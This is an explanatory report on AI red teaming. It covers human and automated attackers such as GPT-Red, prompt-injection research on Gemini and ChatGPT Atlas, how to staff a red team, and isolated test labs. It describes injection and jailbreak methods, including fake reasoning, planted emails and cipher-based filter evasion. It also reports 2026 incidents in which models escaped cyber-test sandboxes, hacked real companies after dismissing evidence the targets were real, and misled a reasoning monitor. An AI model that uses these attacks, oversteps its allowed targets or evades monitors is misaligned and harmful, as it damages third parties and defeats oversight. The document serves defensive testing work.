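Neither contest measures how often real attacks succeed. In the second, competitors could see the agent's conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger, while a dishonest seller on the retailer's marketplace would have to work that out. But competitors had only one turn with the agent, whereas a fraudster can keep talking. Dziemian and colleagues add that a few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results, which makes the choice of testers more important than their number.

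### AI agents as attackers

AI attackers have improved since these contests. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) reran scenarios from the late-2025 contest with AI models attacking GPT-5.1. Single, untested attacks by GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, succeeded on average about as often as the human attacks. GPT-5.5 did better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained specifically to attack other models, did best.

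OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for people. The 13% is ambiguous. If it is the share of scenarios that at least one person broke, GPT-Red far outperformed all the human participants combined. If it is an average over individual attacks, as the paper's wording suggests, GPT-Red only beat the typical human entry. OpenAI also built the attacker and the target, and ran the comparison on its own copy of the contest. Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may find new scenarios or classes of attack.

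A later test also showed that a fixed list of attacks can miss weaknesses that an adaptive attacker finds. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6, then replayed the stored human attacks from the contest. None worked on the new model, though the automated scoring wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red, which could adapt its attacks, still succeeded in just under 4% of attempts. The replay did not test how well people would do if they could adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

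OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with finding a novel class of attack, in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning so that the model treats the text as a conclusion it has already reached. GPT-Red may have refined the method, but the report on the spring 2025 contest had already listed fake reasoning among the human competitors' common strategies, so this example is weak evidence that AI attackers invent kinds of attack that people miss.

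The retailer cannot use GPT-Red, because OpenAI keeps it internal. It also couldn't build something similar, since according to *Agent Against Agent* (2026) that takes about as much computing as fine-tuning a leading model. The paper presents PIMiner, an attacking agent meant to narrow the gap between search programs that need little computing and specially trained attackers. For most companies, the realistic choice is an ordinary model that can test its draft attacks on the assistant. If GPT-5.5's result carries over to other products, such a model should already do at least as well as an average contestant on a well-defined goal.

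AI developers still pay people to attack their systems. OpenAI plans to use GPT-Red alongside human and third-party testers. Gray Swan's contest had run six times by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against agents in commercial use.

### The argument over replacing human testers

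The usual argument for automation is that it provides coverage and repetition. Srivastava and colleagues add that manual testing is slow and expensive, and that people are inconsistent and overlook some lines of attack. The evidence on repetition is strong. The script on Crucible continued after 613 failures, which few people would have done once and nobody would do before every release.

The evidence on coverage is much weaker, because software can send thousands of prompts built on a handful of ideas. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents a method for producing more varied injections, points out that most automated attackers do not optimise for variety. Developers often judge variety by inspection, as Wallace and colleagues did for GPT-Red, so nobody can compare coverage between methods. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search produced.

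Research on conventional security has a similar finding. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which AI models tried to break into the same computer system. The most reliable model fully succeeded in 85% of its runs but never reused a stolen password on another service. It could therefore miss attacks that combine several weaknesses, however often someone ran it.

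Those who want to keep people in red teaming argue that only people supply context, new goals and a judgement of harm. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, compare red teaming with social media moderation, where automated filters removed pictures of women breastfeeding and missed hate speech during the crisis in Myanmar. They accept that automation saves money and can spare testers distressing material, but they want tools that build testers' skills and leave decisions to them. Their argument rests on analogy, not on a test of red teaming. The analogy works best for harms that depend on culture and less well for harms such as an unauthorised refund, which a payment log can confirm.

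Some studies support the claim about context. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions organisers give to people and to AI agents. People can turn a description of a situation into a plan of attack, while agents need detailed directions about method. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a contest in which one team of people working with AI got further on the hardest challenge than any team made up only of AI agents. People who only passed the challenge text to the AI did no better than the AI-only teams. The result comes from one team on one challenge, and some agents failed because they lacked permission to use certain tools, so it shows little about the agents' reasoning.

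The organisers wrote the goals in all of the comparisons, so none of them tests the claim about new goals. OpenAI's staff also chose the three objectives in a demonstration close to the retailer's situation, in which GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red worked out how to achieve all three. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. Open-ended exercises, such as the one in which GPT-4o imitated its user's voice, provide better evidence that people notice unexpected failures. But a language model could probably suggest useful goals too. If the retailer asked one for ways to cheat on refunds, it might well suggest splitting a large refund.

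People still have to settle some questions of harm. Both the 2025 Gray Swan contest and Nasr and colleagues' contest used human judges for disputed results. At OpenAI, it took a person to discover that the last human attack scored as successful against GPT-5.6 had actually failed. These are small corrections to mostly automated scoring, so they justify a human reviewer more than a large team of human attackers.

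*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) points out that earlier research had not fully examined how red teamers, subject experts and automated tools work together in ordinary workplaces. The study draws on interviews with 17 people in China involved in red teaming or related work.

Taken together, the studies no longer support paying people to write many variations of a known attack on a known goal. They also don't support relying on a scan alone, because adaptive attackers, whether human or automated, kept breaking systems that had passed fixed tests. The case for using people is stronger when deciding what to attack, but mainly because nobody has properly tested automation for that task.

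### Dividing the work at the retailer

A sensible division for the retailer would separate the choice of goals from the search for ways to reach them:

| Work | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Choose goals and define what counts as harm | Fraud specialist, customer-service employee and product manager, with suggestions from a language model | Before launch, for every new tool, and every three months |
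| Replay stored attacks and run permission tests | Scanner | After every change |
| Adapt attacks to each goal | An AI attacker that sees the assistant's replies | Before any release that changes the model, instructions, tools or defences |
| Explore freely | A skilled outside tester who knows what defences are in place | Twice a year, and before launching a tool that can move money or data |
| Confirm successes and set their severity | The person who reviews the scans | Whenever the software reports a success |

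The AI attacker need not be expensive. The search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries, and its results varied between runs, so three runs of 200 tries per goal is a reasonable start. For 20 goals, that is 12,000 conversations. At Claude Opus 5.5's September 2026 prices, a short conversation with 3,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs about $0.024, so the total would be roughly $290, not counting the models that write and judge the attacks. The retailer could run the attacks in PyRIT instead of building its own attacker.

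People still have to set up automated attacks carefully. After the developers fixed the split refund, the trick still worked when spread over two conversations. An AI attacker told to obtain more than £50 without approval might have found this gap, but only if it could open a second conversation on the same account. If the testing software reset the account after every attempt, it would miss the gap and report that the fix worked. To detect the false promise in Polish, the attacker would need the written returns policy to compare the replies with, and a Polish speaker should check some of the results.

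Outside testers can then spend their time on work that software does badly. In the two-week exercise, the group proposed 18 attack scenarios but had time for only 12. If the AI attacker had handled the rewording and repetition, the testers could have tried some of the other six. The testers should also know how the defences work, as Nasr and colleagues recommend.

The retailer should record who or what first found each confirmed failure, and whether the scanner or the AI attacker could have found it with the goals it was given. If outside testers spend a year finding only what the software had already reported, the retailer can hire them for fewer days. If they find a critical failure that the software missed, someone should add that failure to the AI attacker's list of goals and check whether related goals are missing too.

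## A dedicated internal team

The retailer's exercises and scans rely on people who are available only for a short time. The hired testers leave after two weeks, and the fraud specialist goes back to fraud cases. A dedicated team's permanent staff can test a product before release without waiting for its manager to invite them, and they can read the instructions, code and logs that an outsider has to guess at. They also have time for research that isn't required for any release.

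Research time is probably the easiest of these to lose. Suppose a tester notices that the retailer's assistant seems to accept any claim of a manager's approval that it finds in a document. In a two-week exercise, the tester writes up one example and moves on, whereas a permanent team can spend a month finding out which tools, documents and models share the weakness.

One assistant would not keep a dedicated team busy, so in this example the retailer has grown into a group with 12 AI products, including a recruitment tool and an agent that reorders stock.

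### Mandate, reporting line and independence

The team needs a written mandate that states which systems it may attack, when product teams must hand them over, and who receives the findings. Without one, testers have to negotiate access every time, and a manager with a launch date can delay testing by replying slowly.

The mandate should also specify who fixes the risks the team finds. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI Red Team only identifies risks, while product teams have the resources to fix them. This separation keeps testers from assessing their own fixes.

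A reasonable compromise is to give the team the same rule as the scan reviewer, so that it can hold a release for a critical finding unless a senior manager signs to overrule it. Product managers would soon look for ways around a team that could veto any release, and they might ignore one that could only advise.

OWASP's 2025 guide has a chapter on mature red teaming but does not specify the team's reporting line, size or independence. A team inside the product department works close to the developers, but its head answers to someone whose success depends on launches. NVIDIA places its AI red team under information security, which gives testers established tools and network access. However, security managers may care less about a chatbot's dangerous advice than about a stolen password. Information security is probably still the best place for the retailer's team, as long as the team head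 can take a disputed finding to an executive who is not responsible for any AI product.

An independent team still has to work closely with others. OWASP recommends that it partner with at least the model risk, enterprise risk, information security and incident response groups. It also recommends broader contact with lawyers, ethics staff and product developers, and suggests that an advisory group from several disciplines review the team's metrics and thresholds. At the retailer, one monthly meeting of six people could cover most of this.

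OWASP warns that AI red teaming has limited value in an organisation that lacks the foundations of secure software development. If any customer can still look up any order by its number, the retailer should hire someone to fix its permissions before hiring an AI red team.

### Size, skills and hiring

Neither Microsoft's paper nor NVIDIA's introduction to its team gives a headcount. Microsoft's paper has 26 authors, but author lists can include executives and leave out staff, so this is only a hint of the team's size.

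A company can estimate how many testers it needs from its workload. The retailer's earlier exercise took 22 days of hired testers' time, including the retest. Two such exercises a year for each of 12 products would take 528 days. If a tester works 220 days a year and spends a third of them on research and training, about 147 remain for exercises, so the retailer needs 3.6 testers, rounded up to four. Two testers would have only 440 working days, too few for the exercises even if they did no research.

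OWASP lists seven essential competencies. A team of four could cover them like this:

| Competency | Use at the retailer | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI architecture and deployment | Tracing how a product review reaches the model and what the output can trigger | Machine-learning engineer |
| Adversarial machine learning | Running automated searches for new attacks | Machine-learning engineer |
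| Prompt engineering and analysis of model behaviour | Adapting an attack that partly works | Everyone |
| Security and penetration testing | Combining a model's failure with a permissions fault | Two security testers |
| Social science and ethics | Judging whether the recruitment tool treats applicants fairly | A specialist from outside the team |
| Risk assessment and threat modelling | Deciding which product to attack first | Head of the team, with the fraud specialist |
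| Technical writing and communication | Describing a finding so that developers can repeat it | Everyone |

Few candidates will have more than two or three of these skills, so it makes sense to hire people whose skills complement each other. NVIDIA prefers to put offensive security staff and data scientists on the same or adjacent teams. It reports that its security staff have contributed to academic papers and that its data scientists have found software flaws that were assigned CVEs, which are public reference numbers.

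A practical hiring test is to give a candidate three hours with a practice assistant and ask for a written report. The number of successful attacks matters less than whether the candidate went after something harmful and whether a stranger could repeat the result.

For training, OWASP suggests research, conferences, internal knowledge sharing and capture-the-flag exercises, which are puzzles like those on Crucible. These puzzles teach people to reach a goal someone else has set. The retailer's testers would learn more about which goals are worth pursuing by spending a week each year answering customers or reviewing refund fraud.

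A team of four cannot know every language and trade. OWASP quotes US government guidance that the quality of red teaming depends on the team's background and expertise, including its awareness of the culture in which people will use the system. Even Microsoft, which has a long-established team, brings in universities, researchers and regional experts through its External Red Team Alliance, described in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026).

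### What Microsoft's team does

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. At first the team looked for ordinary security flaws and for inputs that fooled older kinds of machine-learning models. Between 2021 and October 2024, it carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products.

The team describes each attack by its system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. When a scammer hides instructions in an email to an AI assistant, for example, the weakness is the model's difficulty in telling instructions from data, and the impact might be a malicious link in the assistant's summary. The actor can also be an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful output is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when someone has worked to obtain it.

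The impacts fall broadly into security impacts, such as stolen data and credentials, and safety impacts, such as hate speech, self-harm and child abuse content. Microsoft's summary of the paper also mentions dangerous capabilities and psychosocial harms, such as a chatbot's bad response to a user in distress.

In one of the paper's five case studies, testers found that an application using generative AI to process video relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. An attacker could upload a specially made file to make the server send requests to internal systems that outsiders cannot normally reach. This flaw had little to do with AI, and a team that only wrote prompts would have missed it. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an environment without network access.

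In another operation, the team tested whether a leading language model could run a scam by voice. Testers got past the model's refusals, gave it information about persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The resulting system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no trial with potential victims, so the case shows that a scammer could build such a system, but not how many people would fall for it. The case also illustrates their point that benchmarks measure only harms someone has already defined.

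Several of the paper's eight lessons would save a new team time. Testers should work backwards from a possible harm, as the Japanese guide also recommends, and consider what the model can do. Encoded attacks waste time against a small model that cannot decode them. More capable models can also be riskier. The larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series followed instructions better, which may also have made them easier to jailbreak.

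Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple attacks before mathematically optimised ones, and testing the whole product. In one operation, testers wrote all their prompts by hand. They used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions, then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions. Running the script leaked private user data.

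As the number of products grew, the team could no longer test everything manually, so it built PyRIT, which Microsoft announced in 2024, to automate part of the work. People still judge answers in specialised fields such as medicine and consider how replies would come across in other cultures. When the team tested Phi-3.5 in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, it found that refusals trained only in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. All four languages are widely used, so the result is weak evidence about rarer ones.

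The last lesson is that nobody finishes securing an AI system. Microsoft attacked and repaired Phi-3 over several rounds to make successful attacks more expensive. Microsoft's paper, like OpenAI's on outside testers, does not compare its approach with cheaper methods, but the video case is good evidence for giving a team a broad remit.

NVIDIA's team covers technical, reputational and compliance risks at every stage from collecting training data to retiring a model, so it also looks at problems such as development servers that run without passwords. Google DeepMind researchers continuously run automated attacks against past, current and future versions of a single model family, Gemini. Microsoft's remit would suit the retailer best, because the retailer rents its models and builds products around them.

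### How testers develop a new attack

Research on a new attack usually starts with a hypothesis about a weakness. The retailer's tester suspects that the assistant cannot tell a genuine approval record from a document that merely claims approval. This suspicion has some precedent in Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which reports that government testers got past the company's filters with text falsely claiming that a person had reviewed the content.

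The tester then tries the idea on a test copy of one system. Half the attempts use a document that claims approval, and half use the same document without the claim. If the assistant pays the refund in both cases, the claim is not the cause.

If the idea works, the next task is to find out how far it generalises, by changing the wording, the type of document, the tool and the model one at a time. Google's work on Gemini treats generalisation as a mathematical problem. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, imagine an attacker who plants text in an email or a calendar invitation without knowing what the victim will ask or what private data the conversation contains. The attacker wants a text *x* that maximises

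E[*A*(*M*(*u*, *d*, *x*), *d*)],

where *u* is the user's request, *d* is the private data, *M* is the model's output, and *A* is 1 if that output sends the data to the attacker and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the requests and data that the attacker might encounter. Since nobody knows the real distribution, the researchers used 2,000 invented conversations for each scenario. They developed attacks on some of these and measured them on others, because an attack tuned to a few conversations may fail everywhere else.

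The retailer's team can measure its attack in the same way, on orders it did not use to develop the attack. Suppose the document with the false approval obtains refunds for 34 of 100 new orders, while the same document without it obtains refunds for 2. With 95% confidence, the attack's true success rate is then between about 25% and 43%, and the false approval clearly makes a difference.

The team reports the attack to the people who can defend against it. For a fault in the refund tool, those are the retailer's own developers. If a rented model causes the problem, the team should also tell its provider and agree with them on when to publish. Researchers do not always coordinate disclosure in this way. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes a paper by Dreadnode that printed harmful outputs from Meta's Llama Scout, including steps for making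 chemicals. A co-author confirmed that he had not coordinated disclosure with Meta before publication and said the work was mainly meant to raise awareness. With a warning, Meta could have improved later versions, though it could not have recalled copies of the open model that people had already downloaded.

Finally, the team turns the successful attack into a regression test. It should also keep the method that found the attack. At Google, Shi and colleagues replayed attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5, using 1,799 prompts, and the success rate fell from 92% to 18%. When they ran their search again on the new model, one method still succeeded in 94.6% of attempts in one scenario. They acknowledge that they would have overestimated the new model's security without the second test.

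### Automated attackers at Google and OpenAI

Google's researchers found the first successful prompt injections against Gemini by hand. Manual testing could not keep up because outputs varied from run to run and new versions arrived quickly. The researchers therefore automated the search in several ways. Tree search keeps and improves the most promising attack texts, much as Nasr and colleagues' program did. In actor-critic, a second model suggests improvements based on how likely the target is to comply. Beam search adds random word fragments to a plain request and keeps those that raise the chance of success.

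Tree search needs a way to recognise near misses. Shi and colleagues found that a judge model could not rank failed attacks reliably, so they counted how many character changes would turn the model's output into the exact function call the attacker wanted. A call that sent an email to the right address without the private data therefore scored better than an ordinary summary. Producing a highly successful attack against Gemini 2.0 Flash without defences cost less than $10.

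The researchers generated thousands of variants of the attacks that worked and trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore them and carry on with the user's task. They then attacked the new model afresh, trying to steal a passport number through an email or calendar tool.

| Search method and tool | Success rate, Gemini 2.0 | Success rate, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Actor-critic, email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
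| Beam search, email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Tree search, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic, calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search, calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from about 89% to 42%. Training almost eliminated the attacks built from random fragments but did much less against those in natural language. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may partly explain why tree search still did so well on the calendar.

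An additional instruction not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text, cut the attack success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same instruction had held tree search to a 10.8% success rate on Gemini 2.0, so it seems to account for most of the protection in this scenario. It could also stop users from sharing their own data when they want to. These figures are for the model without the other safeguards in Google's products.

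OpenAI went further and trained the attacker as well. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes work on a browser whose built-in agent reads pages and clicks on the user's behalf. The company trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many attacks and adjusts to produce more like those that earn a reward. Before settling on an attack, the model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacker uses this record, including the reasoning that outsiders do not see, to revise the draft.

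In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks, released it to all Atlas users, and used the attack records to improve monitoring and other safeguards. According to OpenAI, the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming campaign or in outside reports. The company published no success rates, so its account shows that the method can find serious attacks, but not how often it does or how much the update helped.

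Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red, the larger successor to this kind of work, by further training GPT-5.5. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI trained the attacker through self-play, in which it and several defending models improve by competing over many rounds. OpenAI reports that on its hardest direct prompt injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, trained with GPT-Red's help, failed a sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. The benchmark is OpenAI's own, and other changes to the model may explain part of the improvement.

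Training an attacker gets harder as the target improves. Common methods generate a group of *K* attacks on the same task and compare their results. If all the attacks fail or all succeed, the attacker learns nothing because the results don't differ. When each attack succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of a group with mixed results is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* − *p*^*K*. With groups of eight, that is about 83% if one attack in five succeeds, but only 0.8% if one in a thousand does. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) gives this as the reason earlier methods cannot train an effective attacker against the most robust models. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a range of its past models, which probably helped, since older models are easier to beat.

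Trained attackers also tend to repeat themselves. Once one trick earns a reward, training does little to push the attacker toward another. Recent methods counter this by encouraging differences in wording, according to *PIPETTE* (2026). As with the nightly scan, though, new wordings probably help less than new ideas.

An attacker trained on one set of goals may also be unable to pursue others. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) presents a method meant to produce attacks for goals that were not in the model's training. The method starts from an ordinary safety-trained model, which is useful because such models sometimes refuse to help with authorised red teaming, as Dreadnode found.

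The machine-learning engineer could use PyRIT's version of tree search for the retailer's own AI attacker, with the exact refund call as the goal. The attacker needs no special training.

### What access changes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute are government bodies that test AI systems. Anthropic gave both of them unusually deep access to its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that detect and block jailbreaks. The testers received:

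- early versions of the filters, before release
- models with no protection, with full protection and with levels in between
- design documents, known vulnerabilities and detailed content rules
- the filters' scores for each attempt, in real time

The range of models let testers develop an attack on an unprotected model, then adapt it to one layer of defence after another. They could see from the scores how close a failed attack had come to working, which they could not have learned from a result of "blocked" alone.

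The testers found attacks that disguised requests with ciphers or split harmful text into innocent-looking pieces. They also built an automated system that refined a weak jailbreak into a universal one, which works for many requests. Another universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its defences, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack. The testers and Anthropic were in daily contact during critical phases.

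Anthropic credits much of this to the government testers' access, but it did not compare them with an equally skilled group that had less access. The testers also had national security expertise and worked with the company over a long period. Access probably made them faster, but nobody can tell by how much.

Some findings exaggerate the danger because real attackers have no such access. But an attacker often needs inside knowledge only to discover an attack, not to use it. OpenAI's attacker relied on hidden reasoning to write its emails, though anyone could send one. The retailer's team should try to reproduce each serious finding from an ordinary customer account and record the result.

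### How dedicated teams go wrong

A red team can gradually lose its independence from the product teams it tests. Product teams control access to the systems, see the testers every week, and are friendlier after a mild report. Within a year or two, testers may be agreeing on a finding's severity with the product's manager before writing it down. Warning signs include findings that lose a severity level between draft and final report, and risky tools that stay out of scope year after year. The retailer could keep every draft and move testers between products. It could also occasionally hire outsiders to attack something the team has just passed.

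The wrong measures can distort the team's work as well. OWASP suggests tracking the rate at which the team discovers vulnerabilities, along with coverage, false positives and how well fixes work. A target for discoveries would reward testers for reporting many trivial faults, and a falling rate could mean that the products have improved or that the testers have run out of ideas.

A team with time for research may also start to favour attacks that impress other researchers but do not threaten its own products. Dreadnode's attacking agent ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout in about three hours, with a success rate of 85%. But Llama Scout is a mid-size open model from April 2025, and Help Net Security points out that the result is weak evidence about current leading models. The result would be even less useful to a retailer that doesn't use Llama Scout.

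Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly advise trying simple attacks first. They cite a study of 100 web pages that had got past a phishing detector. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks, such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. The advice still makes sense, but one of their arguments for it, that real attackers avoid sophisticated methods because of the expense, has weakened now that an automated search can cost less than $10. The retailer's team could require researchers to name a product, an attacker and a harm before starting most projects, and leave a little time for ideas that don't yet have all three.

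Small teams also depend heavily on a few people, who are in demand elsewhere. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who helped create PyRIT and co-wrote Microsoft's paper, later co-wrote Dreadnode's. Christopher Choquette-Choo worked on Google's Gemini study and, a year later, on GPT-Red at OpenAI. If one of the retailer's four testers leaves, the team could lose everything it knows about the stock-ordering agent. To guard against this, a second tester should repeat each new attack from the written notes alone before the team considers the work finished.

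## Safe test environments and tester welfare

If a tester gets a retailer's AI assistant to email a real customer's order history to a stranger, the retailer has a data breach, even though the tester works for the retailer. Precautions should therefore increase with what the system can do and how many attempts run unsupervised. Testers also need some protection, because their job can involve producing and reading material that most workplaces forbid.

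### Precautions at each stage

For informal testing, a separate account and dummy data are usually enough. The developer should test only with invented orders and sign in as an ordinary customer, since an administrator's account may allow actions that customers can't take. Any email addresses in the dummy data should belong to the retailer, because messages sent to an invented address may reach a real person. A separate account with the model's provider is also useful, because the live assistant will keep working if the provider mistakes the hostile prompts for abuse and suspends the test account.

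Testers in a scheduled exercise work on a copy of the product, and the main danger is that the copy still shares something with the original. Developers often duplicate the original's settings, which may include the key to the live email or payment service. Before the exercise, someone should list every outside service the copy can reach and replace each with a dummy, such as a mail server that stores messages without delivering them.

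Automated scans need limits that software enforces, because nobody watches each attempt. Synthetic credentials are passwords and keys made for the test that open nothing real. If the assistant reveals one, the log proves the leak and no working password has to be changed. A spending limit guards against mistakes in the settings. The retailer's release scan costs about $1,600, including the judge and the assistant's standing instructions. If someone accidentally set all 50,000 attempts to run as ten-turn conversations, the conversations alone would cost about $15,000. A $2,500 limit would stop that scan early without interrupting a normal one.

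Agents with tools need a fully isolated laboratory because they choose their own steps. The retailer's stock-ordering agent can search suppliers' websites, fill in forms and run code, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do under attack. *Building an AI Red Team Program* gives two more reasons for a separate laboratory: malicious software that a model writes during a test should never reach an office laptop, and offensive output could set off the company's own content filters.

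### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026 four AI developers confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests run with the same contractor, Irregular. The company builds simulated networks and measures whether a model can break into them. The models were supposed to attack only invented companies.

Anthropic found its cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own tests, and it stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs:

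- In four runs of one test, a model obtained a real company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data.
- In another test, a model published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model then entered a security company's infrastructure.
- In a third test, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

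Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. By the time it published, it had reached only two of the three, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Irregular had built the environments and chosen the fictional company names, one of which matched a real domain. In its prompt, Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could look. Anthropic had also switched off its usual misuse filters to measure what the models could do without them. The internet connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had checked it. Anthropic concedes that either side could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by testing the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs during the runs. Casar (2026), a US congressman, asked Anthropic again in a letter who, if anyone, had been responsible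 for reviewing the network logs, because its earlier reply had not addressed the question.

Anthropic corrected its first account in two ways. In September it reported a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its original search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used a model to review the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. It also withdrew its claim that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. On closer study, it found that the models had dismissed considerable evidence that the internet was real and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

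Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company during testing. Meta explained that a misconfiguration by the AI testing firm Irregular had given the model internet access, as Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. An unnamed source told Mann that the model had also changed the company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). OpenAI also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for an incident of its own, separate from the Hugging Face attack, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* (2026).

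Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report. In one case, the fictional target again shared its name with a real company, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Google notified the authorities and the three companies. It said it had not needed to announce the incidents publicly because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The model had stopped each time it identified the target as real.

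That is a weak defence, since the model stopped only after it got in. One of Anthropic's models also stopped by itself, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the test from points in the transcript.

### What Irregular and Anthropic changed

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to a human oversight. The contractor disabled the test, reviewed the logs and promised clearer documentation of each setup, more manual review, and repeated checks of fictional names. Irregular says the incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and because most monitoring software would also flag the legitimate attacks in a cyber test.

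In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that the account gave no dates, did not name anyone responsible for the repairs and gave outsiders no way to verify them. He also noticed that it explained the matching name in three ways: as an oversight, as an obscure domain that the initial check had missed, and as a risk that arises when new domains appear after a test is designed. Repeated name checks would directly address only the third.

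Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that the company had paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some remained closed. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has resumed external tests under new rules, which it also follows internally.

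| Part of the setup | Who was responsible | What went wrong | Change since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network connections | Irregular built them; neither company checked them | The internet was open | No internet by default, and a check before every evaluation |
| Fictional names | Irregular | One matched a real domain | Irregular plans to recheck names before each run |
| Instructions to the model | Anthropic | They claimed there was no internet and set no limits | Prompts must state the permitted targets and actions |
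| The task | Irregular built it | Some models could not reach the intended target and looked elsewhere | Testers confirm beforehand that the task has a solution |
| Monitoring | Both | Nobody noticed the intrusions as they happened | A live monitor alerts a person and ends the run |

Under the new rule on prompts, testers should write "you should not access the internet" rather than "you do not have internet access". A model that is told it has no access and then finds a connection may conclude that the connection is part of the game. An instruction not to access the internet remains clear whether or not a connection exists.

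Live monitoring is probably the most valuable change after isolation. Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts, after the tests. Of the 141,006 runs it reviewed in July, six involved an intrusion. If a reviewer checked a random 5% of transcripts, the chance of including at least one of those six would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). An alarm on every connection to an outside address would cover all the runs, and it would rarely go off falsely in a test that needs no internet.

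### What an isolated laboratory needs

The retailer can apply the same lessons to its stock-ordering agent at modest cost. The laboratory needs five things.

By default, the agent runs on a network that blocks all outgoing traffic and contains dummy versions of the suppliers' websites. If the retailer rents the model, the laboratory needs one connection to the provider, which should go through a relay that blocks all other traffic and holds the access key so the agent never sees it. Fictional suppliers should have addresses ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve for testing. No company can register such an address, so a fictional supplier's address can't accidentally match a real one, although an agent with internet access could still search for the supplier's name.

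Every password and key used in testing should work only inside the laboratory and expire when the run ends. Testers should never copy credentials from the live product, even briefly.

**Complete logs** include every prompt, reply, tool call and network connection, with the time of each. The retailer should store them where the agent cannot change them. Network records matter because a model's explanation of its actions may be wrong. Anthropic tested monitors that read the models' reasoning after the event, and the monitors missed the incident with the malicious package because the model's reasoning included a persuasive argument that its surroundings were simulated.

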